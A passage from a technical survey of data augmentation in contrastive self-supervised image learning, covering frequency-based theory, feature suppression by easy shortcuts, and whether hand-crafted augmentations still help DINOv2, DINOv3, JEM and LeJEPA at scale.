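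| 100 | 0.224 | 0.163 | 0.138 | 0.168 |
| 300 | 0.521 | 0.459 | 0.340 | 0.389 |

The best achievable average would rise from top to bottom for any encoder, because the most stable features come first. HaoChen and Ma read the observed rise as evidence that these networks can't split the data into many separate clusters, but the size of the numbers is better evidence. If views do identify their images, an unrestricted encoder could keep all 300 features close to 0, but none of these networks got below 0.34. Some of that gap may be due to imperfect training, or to features that worked on the training images but not on the test images used for scoring.

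### What encoders learn from photographs and from noise

Restricting the encoder lets researchers work out exactly what some networks should learn from real images. Torralba and Weiss did this for a convolutional network with one hidden layer. They wanted to explain why simple augmentations work and why encoders trained only on artificial noise do surprisingly well on photographs.

Their analysis treats a greyscale image as a sum of waves. Low-frequency waves make up broad areas of light and dark, and high-frequency waves make up fine texture. Each wave has a power (its strength) and a phase (its position). The power spectrum, $g(k)$, is the average power at each frequency $k$ across a dataset. In photographs, it falls as frequency rises.

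The main assumption is that the images are stationary, meaning their statistics are the same everywhere in the frame. For instance, neighbouring pixels should be as strongly correlated on the left as on the right. In large stationary images, the powers at different frequencies are nearly independent, and the standard deviation of each power equals its average, $g(k)$.

Torralba and Weiss first considered augmentations that the network can ignore completely. Shifting the image with wrap-around changes only the phases. A change in brightness affects only the zero frequency, and a change in contrast multiplies every power by the same factor, which disappears when the output is rescaled to a fixed length. An idealised blur removes all frequencies above a cut-off and leaves the others alone. The following outputs are therefore the same for every view of an image, up to that rescaling:

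$$y_i(x) = \frac{|\hat{x}(k_i)|^2}{g(k_i)}$$

Here $|\hat{x}(k_i)|^2$ is the image's power at a chosen frequency $k_i$, strictly between zero and the cut-off. Alignment is perfect, and dividing by $g(k_i)$ gives every output the same variance. Uncorrelated outputs with equal variance are also the best possible for uniformity under the loss that Torralba and Weiss used, which matches InfoNCE when the outputs are Gaussian. This rescaling is called whitening, and it is partial here because the encoder measures only some of the frequencies.

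Any set of allowed frequencies gives the same loss, so there is no reason to expect the chosen ones to help with recognition. Harder augmentations make the losses differ. If augmentation adds noise, the network can't be completely invariant to it, and the noise disturbs weak frequencies the most. Let $d_k$ be the average squared change in the power at frequency $k$ between two views, divided by the variance of that power. Then $d_k = 2(1-\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ is the correlation of this power between the two views.

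The best weights then come from a procedure called waterfilling, which engineers also use to divide transmission power among radio channels. The outputs have a total variance of 1 to share among the frequencies. Start with a share $P_k = 0$ for every frequency, then repeatedly give a small amount to the frequency with the lowest value of

$$d_k - \frac{\epsilon}{P_k + \epsilon} - \left(\frac{\epsilon}{P_k + \epsilon}\right)^2$$

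where $\epsilon$ is proportional to the temperature. The more variance a frequency already has, the less it gains from receiving more. Suppose there are three frequencies and $\epsilon = 0.5$:

| Average power $g(k)$ | Change between views $d_k$ | Share of output variance | Relative weight on each unit of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.59 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.41 | 8.4 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

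The weakest frequency gets none of the variance, and the two stronger ones get similar shares even though one has ten times the power of the other. In photographs, where power falls with frequency, the encoder therefore responds most strongly to middle frequencies. It gives less weight to lower frequencies because they are already strong, and to higher ones because they are too unreliable.

This result depends heavily on the architecture. The network squares the output of each filter and averages the result over the whole image, so it can compute only weighted sums of the powers. It can't use phase, which determines where edges form.

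### The experiments, and an exception

Torralba and Weiss trained such networks on six kinds of artificial image and on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. When the views were shifted crops of equal size, the filters became waves on all nine datasets, as predicted. They also became waves when the researchers replaced squaring with ReLU, a more common operation that sets negative values to zero. Waves appeared without any augmentation too, which suggests that they come largely from the pressure towards uniformity and the design of the network. Photographs of centred faces also produced waves, although they are far from stationary, perhaps because averaging over the image hides the differences between positions.

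On CIFAR-10, most of the improvement over random weights came from partial whitening. Torralba and Weiss also whitened the images directly with principal component analysis, without contrastive training, and classified each image by its nearest neighbours. This gave 45% accuracy, or 47% with mirrored copies of the training images, about the same as the trained ReLU networks with most augmentations. Networks trained on artificial images did better on CIFAR-10 when those images had a power spectrum closer to CIFAR-10's. This supports the explanation for learning from noise, at least in small networks, since noise with the right spectrum leads the network to measure the same frequencies.

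The exception was the strong augmentation that practitioners use, which combined flips, crops of random size and shape, and nonlinear colour changes. With it, the filters became localised, responding to small patches of the image instead of waves that cover the whole filter, and accuracy rose above that of partial whitening. Torralba and Weiss suggest that localised filters are better at keeping views aligned under these augmentations, but their theory doesn't predict this. The theory also covers only one hidden layer, so it can't predict what a deep ResNet would learn.

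### Augmentations built to order

In *A Theoretical Characterization of Optimal Data Augmentations in Self-Supervised Learning*, Libo Feigin, Fleissner and Ghoshdastidar (2024) started with a representation they wanted and worked out which augmentations would produce it, reversing the usual question.

They studied kernel models, which convert each input into a long, fixed list of features and then learn a linear function of those features. Their augmentation, with equal probability, either leaves the input unchanged or projects its features onto the few directions that the target representation uses. Alignment makes the encoder discard everything the projection removes, and the terms that prevent collapse make it use every direction that remains. The learned representation matches the target, up to an invertible linear change and a shift, for both VICReg and the spectral contrastive loss.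 Barlow Twins needs a different transformation, found by solving a matrix equation.

If the target in the shape-and-colour example is shape alone, the projection sets the colour code to 0, a value that no real object has. This one unrealistic augmentation is enough to make a linear encoder learn shape and ignore colour, so augmentations don't have to be varied or realistic.

Libo Feigin and colleagues tested the construction on handwritten digits, using the representations of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet as the target. The altered images looked unlike the originals, and different kernels required visibly different alterations to reach the same target. Across three image collections, with a ResNet-50 or a ViT as the target, the average distance between the learned and target representations was between 0.14 and 0.7, compared with 120 for random representations. But the researchers applied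 the projections to the features, and projected features can only be turned back into an image approximately, so the test doesn't show that training on the altered images would work as well.

The construction is of little direct use to practitioners because it requires the target representation, which is what they hope to learn. It can't help them choose between two strengths of colour jitter, for example, when they don't know the best representation. It also doesn't imply that a single arbitrary augmentation is enough, since the projection contains detailed information about the target. For an ordinary neural network, whose features change during training, Libo Feigin and colleagues showed that the target is one of the best solutions, but could not show that training would find it.

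### Adjusting a prediction for the encoder

After ranking features by how well they survive augmentation, a designer should consider how easily the chosen encoder can compute each one. In the 50-number example, accounting for a linear encoder lowers the correlation of the useless numbers from 1 to 0.75 and changes which numbers the encoder is predicted to learn. Nobody can do this calculation exactly for a deep network, so in practice the designer does a short training run instead. The run should use the intended architecture, because a ranking of augmentation sets from a ResNet may not hold for a ViT.

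The choice of architecture matters more when the augmentations vary less. Zaliaduonis and colleagues trained a general-purpose network on data generated from three hidden coordinates. When all three could differ between views, a linear probe recovered them with an $R^2$ of at least 0.99. When one coordinate stayed fixed, $R^2$ fell to between 0.05 and 0.25 for four of the five ways of generating the data, and to 0.72 for the fifth. Encoders designed to reverse the generating process raised $R^2$ to at least 0.88, but a designer rarely knows that process for real images.

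On CIFAR-10, the same researchers found that ResNet-18 beat a ViT, which beat a fully connected network, and that the gaps widened without cropping. Adding the other augmentations to cropping helped ResNet-18 and the ViT but made little difference to the fully connected network. Unlike Saunshi and colleagues, they found a clear difference between ResNet-18 and the ViT even with full augmentation, possibly because they trained for 200 epochs (passes through the data) instead of 1,000.

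If every image has its own mark, such as a serial number or a compression pattern, the designer should assume that a flexible encoder can learn it, even if a ResNet trained on the same images did not. The 16-pixel test covered only one kind of mark, on small images, so it doesn't show that convolutional networks won't learn others. Removing the mark, or altering it independently in each view, is more reliable than expecting the architecture to ignore it.

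The contrastive loss is a poor guide for choosing between architectures or deciding when to stop training. In one of Torralba and Weiss's CIFAR-10 runs, accuracy peaked at around epoch 100 and then fell, although the loss kept improving as the network moved on to higher frequencies. Measuring accuracy on a small labelled set at intervals during training would reveal such a drop. An untrained encoder and simple partial whitening are also worth scoring on the same set, because a trained encoder that barely beats them has probably gained little from its augmentations.

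## Finding easy features that crowd out the ones wanted

In feature suppression, an encoder learns one feature that is enough to solve the training task and neglects other usable ones. It can neglect even a feature that its architecture computes easily and that every augmentation preserves. This happened with Tian and colleagues' videos, where the encoder learned the background and neglected the digit. Counting bits of information shows why an encoder can neglect a feature that every augmentation preserves.

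### Ten bits are enough for 1,024 images

Telling 1,024 images apart takes 10 bits, because $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. Suppose an encoder has to pick a view's partner from 1,024 candidates, and each image carries a random code that survives augmentation. An encoder that detects only the code can rule out every candidate with a different code. The table gives this encoder's average InfoNCE loss when the temperature is so low that the ruled-out candidates add nothing to the sum in the loss's denominator.

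| Bits in the code | Other candidates with the same code, on average | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,023 | 6.93 |
| 5 | 32 | 3.48 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.57 |
| 15 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

With 10 shared bits, everything else in the photographs can lower the loss by only another 0.57. The bits don't have to mean anything, and can come from several features together. A larger batch helps very little, because doubling the number of candidates requires only one more bit, so SimCLR's batch of 4,096 photographs requires 12 bits.

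Ten bits about breed and pose would lower the loss as much as ten bits from a serial number. Which bits the encoder uses depends on how easy they are to compute and how well they survive augmentation.

### A lens defect that gave away the answer

This problem predates modern contrastive learning. In *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction*, Doersch, Gupta and Efros (2015) trained a network to predict which of eight positions one patch of a photograph occupied relative to another nearby patch. They hoped this would require recognising objects and their parts. The network could also infer the position from lines and textures that continued from one patch to the next, so the researchers left a gap of about half a patch between them and shifted each patch randomly by up to 7 pixels.

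The task needs only three bits of information, and for some images the network got them from chromatic aberration, which occurs because lenses focus different wavelengths slightly differently. In some cameras this shrinks one colour channel, usually green, towards the centre of the picture. The colour fringes in a patch then show where it was in the frame, and the positions of two patches give the answer. Doersch and colleagues noticed this when they looked up patches with similar representations and sometimes got unrelated things from the same part of the frame.

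To confirm this, they trained a network to predict each patch's absolute position. On the 10% of images where it did best, its error was 0.255, compared with 0.371 for always guessing the centre. Removing the colour difference between green and magenta raised the error to 0.321. This rise is better evidence than the comparison with guessing, because selecting the best 10% makes the network look more accurate than it is overall.

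Doersch and colleagues tried two fixes. One removed the green–magenta component from every pixel, which turns pure green into grey. The other kept one randomly chosen colour channel in each patch and replaced the other two with noise. The two performed similarly when the network was used for object detection. *Improvements to context based self-supervised learning* (2017) instead blurred the colour and left the brightness sharp, which hides the fringes but preserves some of the colour pattern.

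### Making one feature easier on purpose

In *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, Chen, Luo and Li (2020) built three kinds of images with competing features and gradually made one feature stronger.

In a first experiment, researchers added a handwritten digit to each ImageNet photograph, repeating it in nine fixed places. As they increased the number of different digits in the training set, a linear probe on SimCLR's representation got better at recognising digits and much worse at recognising ImageNet classes. Changing the batch size or the depth of the projection head made almost no difference. A network trained on the ImageNet labels kept nearly the same accuracy throughout.

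They then placed two digits on a blank canvas, keeping one 20 pixels wide and enlarging the other. The table gives linear-probe accuracy on the small digit, in per cent.

| Width of the other digit (pixels) | SimCLR, temperature 0.2 | SimCLR, temperature 0.05 | Trained on labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 98.7 | 97.8 | 99.1 |
| 40 | 98.3 | 96.2 | 99.2 |
| 50 | 87.5 | 96.5 | 99.2 |
| 60 | 24.9 | 88.5 | 99.1 |
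| 80 | 20.3 | 39.9 | 99.0 |

An untrained network scores about 16.5%, so at a temperature of 0.2 the encoder learned almost nothing about the small digit. Its accuracy on the growing digit stayed above 97%. The network trained on labels could still classify the small digit, so the encoder's accuracy on it fell because of competition from the growing digit.

For the third test, Chen, Luo and Li added extra channels to each image's red, green and blue. These held a random binary number, repeated at every pixel, that augmentation never changed. Fewer than 15 added bits were enough to make a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 ignore the picture completely, which fits the table of losses above. Changing the contrastive loss or batch size, or adding a memory of past negatives, didn't prevent this. A preliminary trial with BYOL, which uses no negatives, also showed suppression. On handwritten digits,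 the bits did much less harm to a variational autoencoder, which learns by reconstructing its input.

Saunshi and colleagues' ResNet-18 made little use of a code that occupied 16 pixels, probably because a convolutional network can detect such a code far less easily than one repeated at every pixel. Chen, Luo and Li acknowledge that their images are not fully realistic. The images show what a very easy feature can do, but not how often real photographs contain one.

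### The lowest loss doesn't require every feature

An encoder can minimise the loss and still suppress a feature. *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (Robinson, Sun and colleagues, 2021) defines a feature as suppressed if the encoder's outputs have the same distribution whatever the feature's value. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, one encoder that minimises the InfoNCE loss suppresses a given feature and another keeps it.

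Suppose each image has several independent features, augmentation preserves them all, and each one is varied enough to cover the whole output sphere evenly. An encoder that outputs any one of these features alone maps both views of an image to the same point and spreads the images evenly. Alignment and uniformity are then both perfect, so with unlimited negatives the loss is as low as possible, whichever feature the encoder uses. *Your contrastive learning problem is secretly a distribution alignment problem* (2025) attributes this weakness to the uniformity term, which different features can satisfy equally well.

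This is consistent with the content theorem, which assumes the encoder has one output for each content variable. In Robinson and colleagues' setting, a single feature can fill all the outputs, leaving no room for other features.

They also trained 33 encoders on images that varied in colour, shape and texture. Encoders with a lower InfoNCE loss tended to be better at colour but worse at shape and texture. Picking the encoder with the lowest loss would therefore probably have given one that was poor at shape. The encoders differed in their training settings, so the correlation doesn't prove that lowering the loss made them worse at shape and texture.

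### Harder negatives trade one feature for another

If an encoder relies on colour, one remedy is to compare objects of the same colour. Robinson and colleagues made matching harder by lowering the temperature, which gives more weight to the most similar negatives, and by sampling negatives that resembled the view being matched. The encoder then captured shape and texture better, but colour worse.

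The paper's second theorem explains this trade-off. If the positive and all the negatives are always the same colour, the best encoder spreads its outputs for red objects evenly over the whole sphere, and does the same for blue objects. The outputs then have the same distribution for both colours, which is the definition of suppressing colour.

Implicit feature modification tries to avoid the trade by altering the representations instead of choosing different images. For each view, it moves the positive's representation away and the negatives' representations closer, by a small amount $\varepsilon$, in the direction that raises the loss most. This weakens whatever the encoder currently uses to make the match. The calculation needs no extra passes through the network, because the modified loss is simply

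$$\ell_\varepsilon = -\log \frac{\exp((s^+ - \varepsilon)/\tau)}{\exp((s^+ - \varepsilon)/\tau) + \sum_k \exp((s^-_k + \varepsilon)/\tau)}$$

In the earlier example, the positive had a similarity of 0.9, three negatives had 0.1 and the temperature was 0.5. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the positive's similarity falls to 0.8 and each negative's rises to 0.2. The loss rises from 0.47 to 0.64, so the encoder again has something to improve on a match it had nearly solved. Counting each negative $\exp(2\varepsilon/\tau) \approx 1.5$ times would raise the loss by the same amount.

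Training minimises the average of the ordinary and modified losses, so the encoder still benefits from the features it already has. On the coloured shapes, this improved the encoding of colour, shape and texture together at all three temperatures tested. The gains on real images were smaller. Accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes rose from 80.4% to 81.1% at the best setting. On lung scans, the $R^2$ for predicting one breathing-test result rose from 0.566 to 0.615, but some other outcomes showed no statistically significant gain. Standard augmentations may already have removed the worst shortcuts from ordinary photographs, leaving less for the method to fix.

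### Deleting the easy feature some of the time

Tamkin, Glasgow and colleagues (2022) argue in *Feature Dropout* that augmentations reduce suppression by occasionally deleting an easy feature. They point out that common practice doesn't fit the usual account, in which an augmentation specifies what the encoder should ignore and so should never destroy information that a task needs. Repeated brightness shifts can turn any picture black, so an encoder fully invariant to them would represent all pictures alike. Researchers who wanted invariance to hue could convert every image to grey, but they usually don't.

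These points count against exact invariance, but less against the augmentation graph, where invariance is a matter of degree. The experiments are more informative. Tamkin and colleagues overlaid a shape, digits or letters on CIFAR-10 images and measured how well a linear probe could identify both the original object and the overlay. They compared SimCLR's augmentations with a viewmaker, a second network trained to make the views as hard as possible to match by adding a limited disturbance to each one. The viewmaker often made the overlay unreadable, for example by drawing a square around a shape. They also tested a viewmaker masked so that it couldn't alter the overlay.

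Each cell gives accuracy on the CIFAR-10 object first, then accuracy on the overlay, both in per cent.

| Overlay | SimCLR's augmentations | Viewmaker | Masked viewmaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 76.0 / 100.0 | 79.8 / 100.0 | 26.0 / 95.8 |
| Digits | 58.8 / 86.7 | 69.3 / 94.3 | 50.7 / 95.0 |
| Letters | 74.8 / 94.1 | 71.9 / 96.9 | 23.2 / 71.8 |

The masked viewmaker is the best evidence because it differs from the ordinary one only in leaving the overlay alone. With shapes as the overlay, masking cut accuracy on the CIFAR-10 object from 79.8% to 26.0%. Without any overlay, the ordinary viewmaker scored 84.5% and SimCLR's augmentations scored 86.2%, so the viewmaker isn't simply a better set of augmentations.

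The same pattern appeared in recordings of spoken digits over background noise. The viewmaker gave 60.8% accuracy on the digits and 97.0% on the type of noise. The better of two hand-crafted augmentation sets gave 53.6% and 43.3%.

### Why noise in one feature speeds up the others

Tamkin and colleagues also analysed a linear encoder with one output per feature. The encoder learns a feature by turning the matching output's weight vector towards the feature's true direction. The push on each feature is roughly proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability that the loss assigns to the correct partner.

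If an easy feature has raised $p$ to 0.99, every other feature gets a push of about 0.01. Adding noise to the easy feature until $p$ drops to 0.6 would raise that push to 0.4, which is 40 times larger. Tamkin and colleagues proved that such noise makes the next training step, on average, turn the other features' weights closer to their true directions. The proof requires small weights and small steps, and covers features that the encoder has not yet learned well.

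The theorem covers one step, so the paper simulates 150 steps with one weak feature and 50 dominant ones. Adding noise to the dominant features after step 50 sped up learning of the weak feature and did little harm to the others.

Whether easy features crowd out others depends on the loss. In Simon and colleagues' equations for Barlow Twins, each feature grows at its own rate, and the model learns shape at the same time however often colour flips. With InfoNCE, learning one feature can slow the learning of another, because the gradient shrinks once matching becomes easy.

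The probe identified Tamkin and colleagues' overlays with at least 94% accuracy. Under the content theorem, the overlays would count as style because the viewmaker sometimes changes them, so the encoder should drop them. The result doesn't cleanly refute the theorem, because the probe used a layer before the projection head, where style often survives. But the augmentation graph explains the result more naturally. Occasional deletion lowers a feature's eigenvalue without bringing it to zero, so the encoder can still learn the feature if it has enough output dimensions.

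Invariance and feature dropout are therefore largely compatible. Changing a feature in nearly every view teaches the encoder to ignore it, while changing it in only some views mainly helps the encoder learn other features. Moummad and colleagues' plant photographs may be a natural example of this, since colour jitter improved species recognition even though colour helps tell species apart. However, the overlays are artificial, and the experiments don't show how often to delete a feature in ordinary photographs.

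### Training prefers the simpler encoder

When several encoders reach the same lowest loss, the training procedure determines which one is learned. Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, attribute feature suppression partly to simplicity bias, the tendency of gradient descent to find simple solutions, and measure simplicity by the size of the weights.

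In their model, a linear encoder trains with the spectral contrastive loss on images that have a class (dog or cat), a subclass (fluffy or not) and a background. If the encoder has too few outputs for all the features, then of the encoders that minimize the loss, the one with the smallest weights keeps the features that vary most across images. It drops the class if the backgrounds vary more, even though another encoder with the same loss keeps the class. Nobody has proved that gradient descent always finds the smallest weights for this kind of loss, but in simulations it dropped the class feature when the theorem predicted it would.

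More outputs should therefore reduce suppression. Xue and colleagues added two random bits to CIFAR-10 and widened a ResNet-18, which also enlarges its representation. Accuracy on the finer classes rose from 34.4% at a width of 4 to 72.0% at 64 and 76.7% at 128. Wider networks are usually more accurate anyway, so reduced suppression may explain only part of this gain.

Extra outputs don't always help. Suppose each image has its own irrelevant feature, and augmentation disturbs the class but leaves that feature unchanged. Xue and colleagues proved that the smallest-weight encoder then doesn't capture the class, however many outputs it has. The remedy is an augmentation that disrupts the irrelevant feature.

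Labels can help too. On handwritten digits with random bits, giving equal weight to a supervised loss raised accuracy from 61.2% to 79.4%.

When training pairs occur naturally, as with images and their captions, there may be no augmentation to adjust. *Reducing Predictive Feature Suppression in Resource-Constrained Contrastive Image-Caption Retrieval* (Bleeker, Yates and de Rijke, 2022) gives the example of a small batch in which the words "kitten" and "dog" are enough to match every photograph to its caption. The encoders can then match the pairs without representing anything else the captions describe. Adding a decoder that reconstructs a general-purpose representation of the caption improved retrieval when training kept the reconstruction error below a set limit, but not when training minimised that error as a second loss.

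### Noise that both views share

Two augmented views of a microscope image come from the same noisy recording, so they share its noise pattern, a shortcut that ordinary augmentations don't target. *Breaking Noise Shortcuts in Self-Supervised Learning via Noise-Aligned View Generation* (Patil and Wang, 2026) builds on a result by Van Assel and colleagues showing that, for linear encoders with additive noise, more data alone can't remove this problem. Augmentation has to disturb every noise component more than it disturbs the weakest feature the encoder should learn, relative to how much each naturally varies.

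Adding suitable noise is difficult because its strength often depends on the brightness of the image. Patil and Wang's method has four steps:

1. Learn a rescaling of brightness that makes the noise equally strong everywhere.
2. Estimate the clean image with an existing denoiser.
3. Add fresh, independent noise to each view.
4. Reverse the rescaling.

On fluorescence images of cells, combining rescaling with fresh noise raised accuracy at identifying cell-cycle stage by up to 28.6 percentage points over standard training, and up to about 27 points over training on denoised images. Patil and Wang found that rescaling without the noise did no better than standard training, and that BYOL collapsed when they added noise without rescaling.

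They also measured how much of the variation in a representation came from noise. On CIFAR-10 with strong artificial noise, the method reduced this share from 11.5% to 6.3%, so the encoder became less sensitive to noise but was still affected by it.

*Fisher Contrastive Learning to Mitigate Feature Suppression* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) changes the loss instead. The new loss rewards differences between images that are large relative to the differences between views of the same image, summed over all directions in the representation. The resulting encoder outperformed the self-supervised baselines in simulations and in diagnosing a rare leukaemia from blood-cell images. But the final test group had only 24 patients, so one patient's result changes accuracy by about four percentage points.

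Wu and colleagues define suppression relative to a chosen list of target features that a linear readout should recover. This is useful because a feature has to be named before anyone can tell whether an encoder has suppressed it.

### A check before training

Before training, a practitioner can list the features that later tasks will need, then trace one input from its recording to the two finished views and list everything else that no random step changes. For a photograph, this might include sensor noise, compression patterns, a border, a printed date and traces of the camera. Camera traces can also matter once an encoder is in use.

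The next step is to estimate how many bits each item carries within a batch. A border that is identical on every image carries none. The camera's identity carries 2 bits if four cameras are equally common, and a noise pattern unique to each image can identify every image by itself. Bits from independent items add up, so five independent marks with 2 bits each can distinguish up to 1,024 images.

Each item on the list then needs a decision:

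| Decision | When it makes sense | Example | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomise it | Each view can get its own independent value | Fresh sensor noise | Unrealistic values may leave the original detectable |
| Delete it | No task needs it and removal leaves no trace | Cropping off a printed date | Incomplete removal leaves a fainter shortcut |
| Accept it | A task needs it, or it carries very few bits | Flower colour in plant photographs | It may still suppress a harder feature |

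Randomising an easy feature is usually safer than deleting it when both are possible, as the cell images suggest. If a task needs the feature, altering it in only some of the views is a compromise between randomising it and leaving it unchanged. For a known attribute such as the camera model, another option is to fill each batch with images from one camera, so the camera can't help the encoder match views. But if one camera took most of the pictures of a rare species, this may make the encoder worse at recognising that species.

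The list will miss shortcuts that nobody has thought of, as Doersch and colleagues' first precautions did. After a short trial run, checking whether the nearest neighbours of a few dozen images share something irrelevant can reveal some of them. Comparing the images whose views become similar early in training with those that lag behind can also help. In *Making Self-supervised Learning Robust to Spurious Correlation via Learning-speed Aware Sampling*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave most images in each CIFAR-10 class the same kind of corruption. SimCLR learned to match the views of those images faster than the views of the exceptions. Sampling the slower images more often narrowed the gap and improved linear-probe accuracy, without anyone having to identify the shortcut first.

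## Deciding whether hand-crafted augmentations are still needed at scale

Most of the evidence for colour jitter, blur and similar augmentations comes from encoders trained on about a million images or fewer, but the largest encoders now train on more than a hundred times as many. Moutakanni and colleagues (2024) used DINOv2 to test whether hand-crafted augmentations still matter at that scale. DINOv2 keeps DINO's slow-moving teacher and adds a second task, in which the student network predicts the teacher's outputs for patches masked in the student's input.

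### Four ways to make the views

Moutakanni and colleagues compared four settings:

| Setting | How it makes the views of one image |
|---|---|
| Original | Random resized crops, with flips, colour jitter, greyscale, blur and solarisation drawn separately for each view |
| Shared | The same augmentations, but every view of an image gets the same random colour changes |
| Crop+Resize | Random resized crops only |
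| Crop | Crops only, without random resizing |

The Shared setting separates the effect of enforced invariance from the effect of more varied training images, which earlier comparisons had mixed together. In the Original setting, one view of the dog photograph may be greenish and the other grey, so the encoder has to ignore colour to match them. In the Shared setting, both views are greenish on one pass through the data and both are grey on the next. The encoder still sees the dog in many colours during training, but it isn't trained to give the green dog and the grey dog the same representation. The difference between Original and Shared therefore measures the value of enforced invariance, and the difference between Shared and Crop+Resize measures the value of more varied images.

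When DINOv2 trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs, Original beat Shared by 1.3 percentage points. With 142 million images, the gap shrank to 0.4 points. Given enough data, DINOv2 learned strong representations from crops alone, even without random resizing. On more specialised images (medical scans, satellite pictures, logos and road signs), removing the hand-crafted augmentations improved some results and worsened others.

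Even the larger gap is surprisingly small, given that two crops in the Shared setting still have similar colour histograms, and matching crops by colour seemed to be the shortcut that held SimCLR back. DINOv2 may be less vulnerable to this shortcut because it uses no negatives, so it gains less from distinguishing each photograph from the others, or because it also has to predict hidden patches.

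### Augmentation as a larger dataset

Moutakanni and colleagues concluded that hand-crafted augmentations help mainly by enlarging the dataset. If so, the value of these augmentations should depend on how often the encoder trains on each image. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, trained DINOv2's successor for a million steps on 4,096 images at a time, or about 4.1 billion images counting repeats. In a run of that length, an encoder would train on each ImageNet photograph about 3,200 times, but on each image in a collection of 142 million only about 29 times. DINOv3's main collection has 1.7 billion images, so the model trained on most of them about twice.

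However, the size of the whole collection can be misleading. Siméoni and colleagues devoted 10% of DINOv3's training to batches drawn only from ImageNet, so the model trained on each of those photographs about 320 times. Augmentation may still matter for a small, heavily repeated part of a huge collection.

Supervised training shows the effect of repetition more directly. In *You May Be Running the Wrong Inception Crop*, Chou (2026) trained small vision transformers on ImageNet labels, varying the number of passes over the data and the smallest crop allowed. Allowing smaller crops makes the augmentation stronger. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

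| Passes through the data | Crops from 2.5% of the image | Crops from 10% | Crops from 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 67.1 | 68.3 | 69.7 |
| 150 | 78.6 | 78.8 | 78.4 |
| 300 | 79.8 | 79.6 | 78.9 |

The mildest crops were best for short training and worst for long training, so augmentations that do best in a short trial run can be too weak for the full run. A contrastive encoder might have a different best setting, since its crops also determine what the two views share.

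Chou also found that TensorFlow produces more small crops than PyTorch from the same settings. With 30 passes and a lower limit of 2.5%, this cut accuracy from 67.1% to 64.6%. Anyone copying a published crop range should therefore check which library it was used with.

Larger models complicate the argument for dropping augmentations. Moutakanni and colleagues found that the gap between Original and Shared grew with model size, which would make sense if larger networks exhaust the variety in a dataset sooner. Sunagad, Jesslen and Kortylewski (2026) saw a related problem in *Two Global Crops Suffice* when they trained DINOv2 on ImageNet. Their largest model reached 74.6% accuracy with a nearest-neighbour classifier, while a smaller one reached 80.7% with a third as many training passes. They suspect overfitting. A team that increases its data and model size together therefore can't assume that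 the gap will close.

The DINOv2 comparison is also limited because it covers one algorithm and most of its runs kept masking, which is itself a strong random alteration of the input. On small datasets, changing the other training settings could reverse the result. A laboratory that can run only ImageNet-sized experiments might therefore draw the wrong conclusion about training at scale. It might also misjudge whether augmentations are needed on a small dataset if it uses settings tuned for a huge one.

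### An encoder that still needs colour changes

A newer method, JEM, shows how much the answer depends on the training objective. Seitzer, Oquab and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *Scalable Patch-Level Self-Supervised Learning*. JEM matches individual patches instead of summaries of whole images. It takes overlapping crops, lines them up on a common grid and trains a student network to predict the teacher's output for every patch that both crops contain. It also changes each crop's colours independently, using the standard BYOL colour augmentations.

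Seitzer and colleagues removed one part of this procedure at a time, training on ImageNet-22k, which has about 14 million images. They measured classification on ImageNet and segmentation on ADE20k, where a linear probe labels every part of a scene. The segmentation score is the average overlap between predicted and true regions, out of 100.

| What they removed | Classification accuracy (%) | Segmentation score |
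|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.8 | 48.1 |
| Small local crops | 81.2 | 46.2 |
| Masking | 82.3 | 45.3 |
| The shift between student and teacher crops | 82.8 | 46.6 |
| Independent colour changes | 74.8 | 31.4 |

Without independent colour changes, JEM lost 8 points of classification accuracy and about a third of its segmentation score. On a dataset a tenth the size, DINOv2 had lost only 1.3 points when its views shared their colour changes.

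Seitzer and colleagues believe that JEM uses pixel detail as a shortcut. That is plausible because the matching patches show the same piece of the scene. If their colours also agree, the student can match a patch of lawn by its exact shade and texture without representing that it is grass. DINOv2's main loss compares summaries of different crops, which have fewer pixels in common, and its patch loss applies only to patches masked in the student's input. The ablation doesn't test this explanation, but it shows that 14 million images are not enough to make colour changes unnecessary for every method.

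Cropping has a similar role in DINO's image-level loss. Sunagad and colleagues trained DINO on ImageNet with two large crops per image and tested whether its patch features could match corresponding points on different objects, such as the left ears of two dogs. The features matched 31.2% of the points correctly. When both views came from the same crop and differed only in colour and similar changes, the figure fell to 20.1%. Pairing crops of two different images from the same class reduced it to 7.3%. All of these runs kept the colour changes, so they show that colour changes can't replace different crops, but they don't test whether different crops would be enough on their own.

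### What current encoders use

Leading encoders have kept most of the older recipe. DINOv3 makes two global crops and eight smaller local crops of each image, and in half of the global crops the student receives only 50–90% of the patches. It also randomly stretches or shrinks each patch's position coordinates, which is meant to help with images of different sizes and shapes. Siméoni and colleagues leave the remaining settings, including those for colour changes, to their released configuration files.

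They did publish a comparison of training data, based on shorter runs. Replacing uncurated web images with their final mixture raised ImageNet accuracy from 84.8% to 87.2%, and accuracy on a large collection of plant and animal species from 70.1% to 87.0%. For a team with a very large pool of images, choosing which ones to train on may therefore matter more than choosing between Original and Shared, which differ by 0.4 points.

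*LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) replaces many of the devices that other methods use against collapse, including the teacher network, with a penalty that pushes the representations towards a Gaussian distribution with equal spread in every direction. It still depends on multiple crops, and its standard set-up uses two global and six local ones. On ImageNet, with four views in total, accuracy was 53.1% with one global view and 72.3% with two. With two global views, increasing the total from four to ten added less than 2 percentage points. Preventing collapse doesn't determine what two views should have in common, so someone still has to choose how to make them.

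Masked prediction avoids independent colour changes because its input and target come from the same crop, but it may need more computation. In Seitzer and colleagues' comparison of encoders trained on ImageNet, CAPI, which predicts a category for each hidden patch, reached 82.9% accuracy and JEM reached 82.8%. However, CAPI processed about nine times as many patches during training and scored lower on segmentation (31.9 against 46.4). The methods also differ in other ways, so augmentation probably explains only part of the gap.

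### Specialised images

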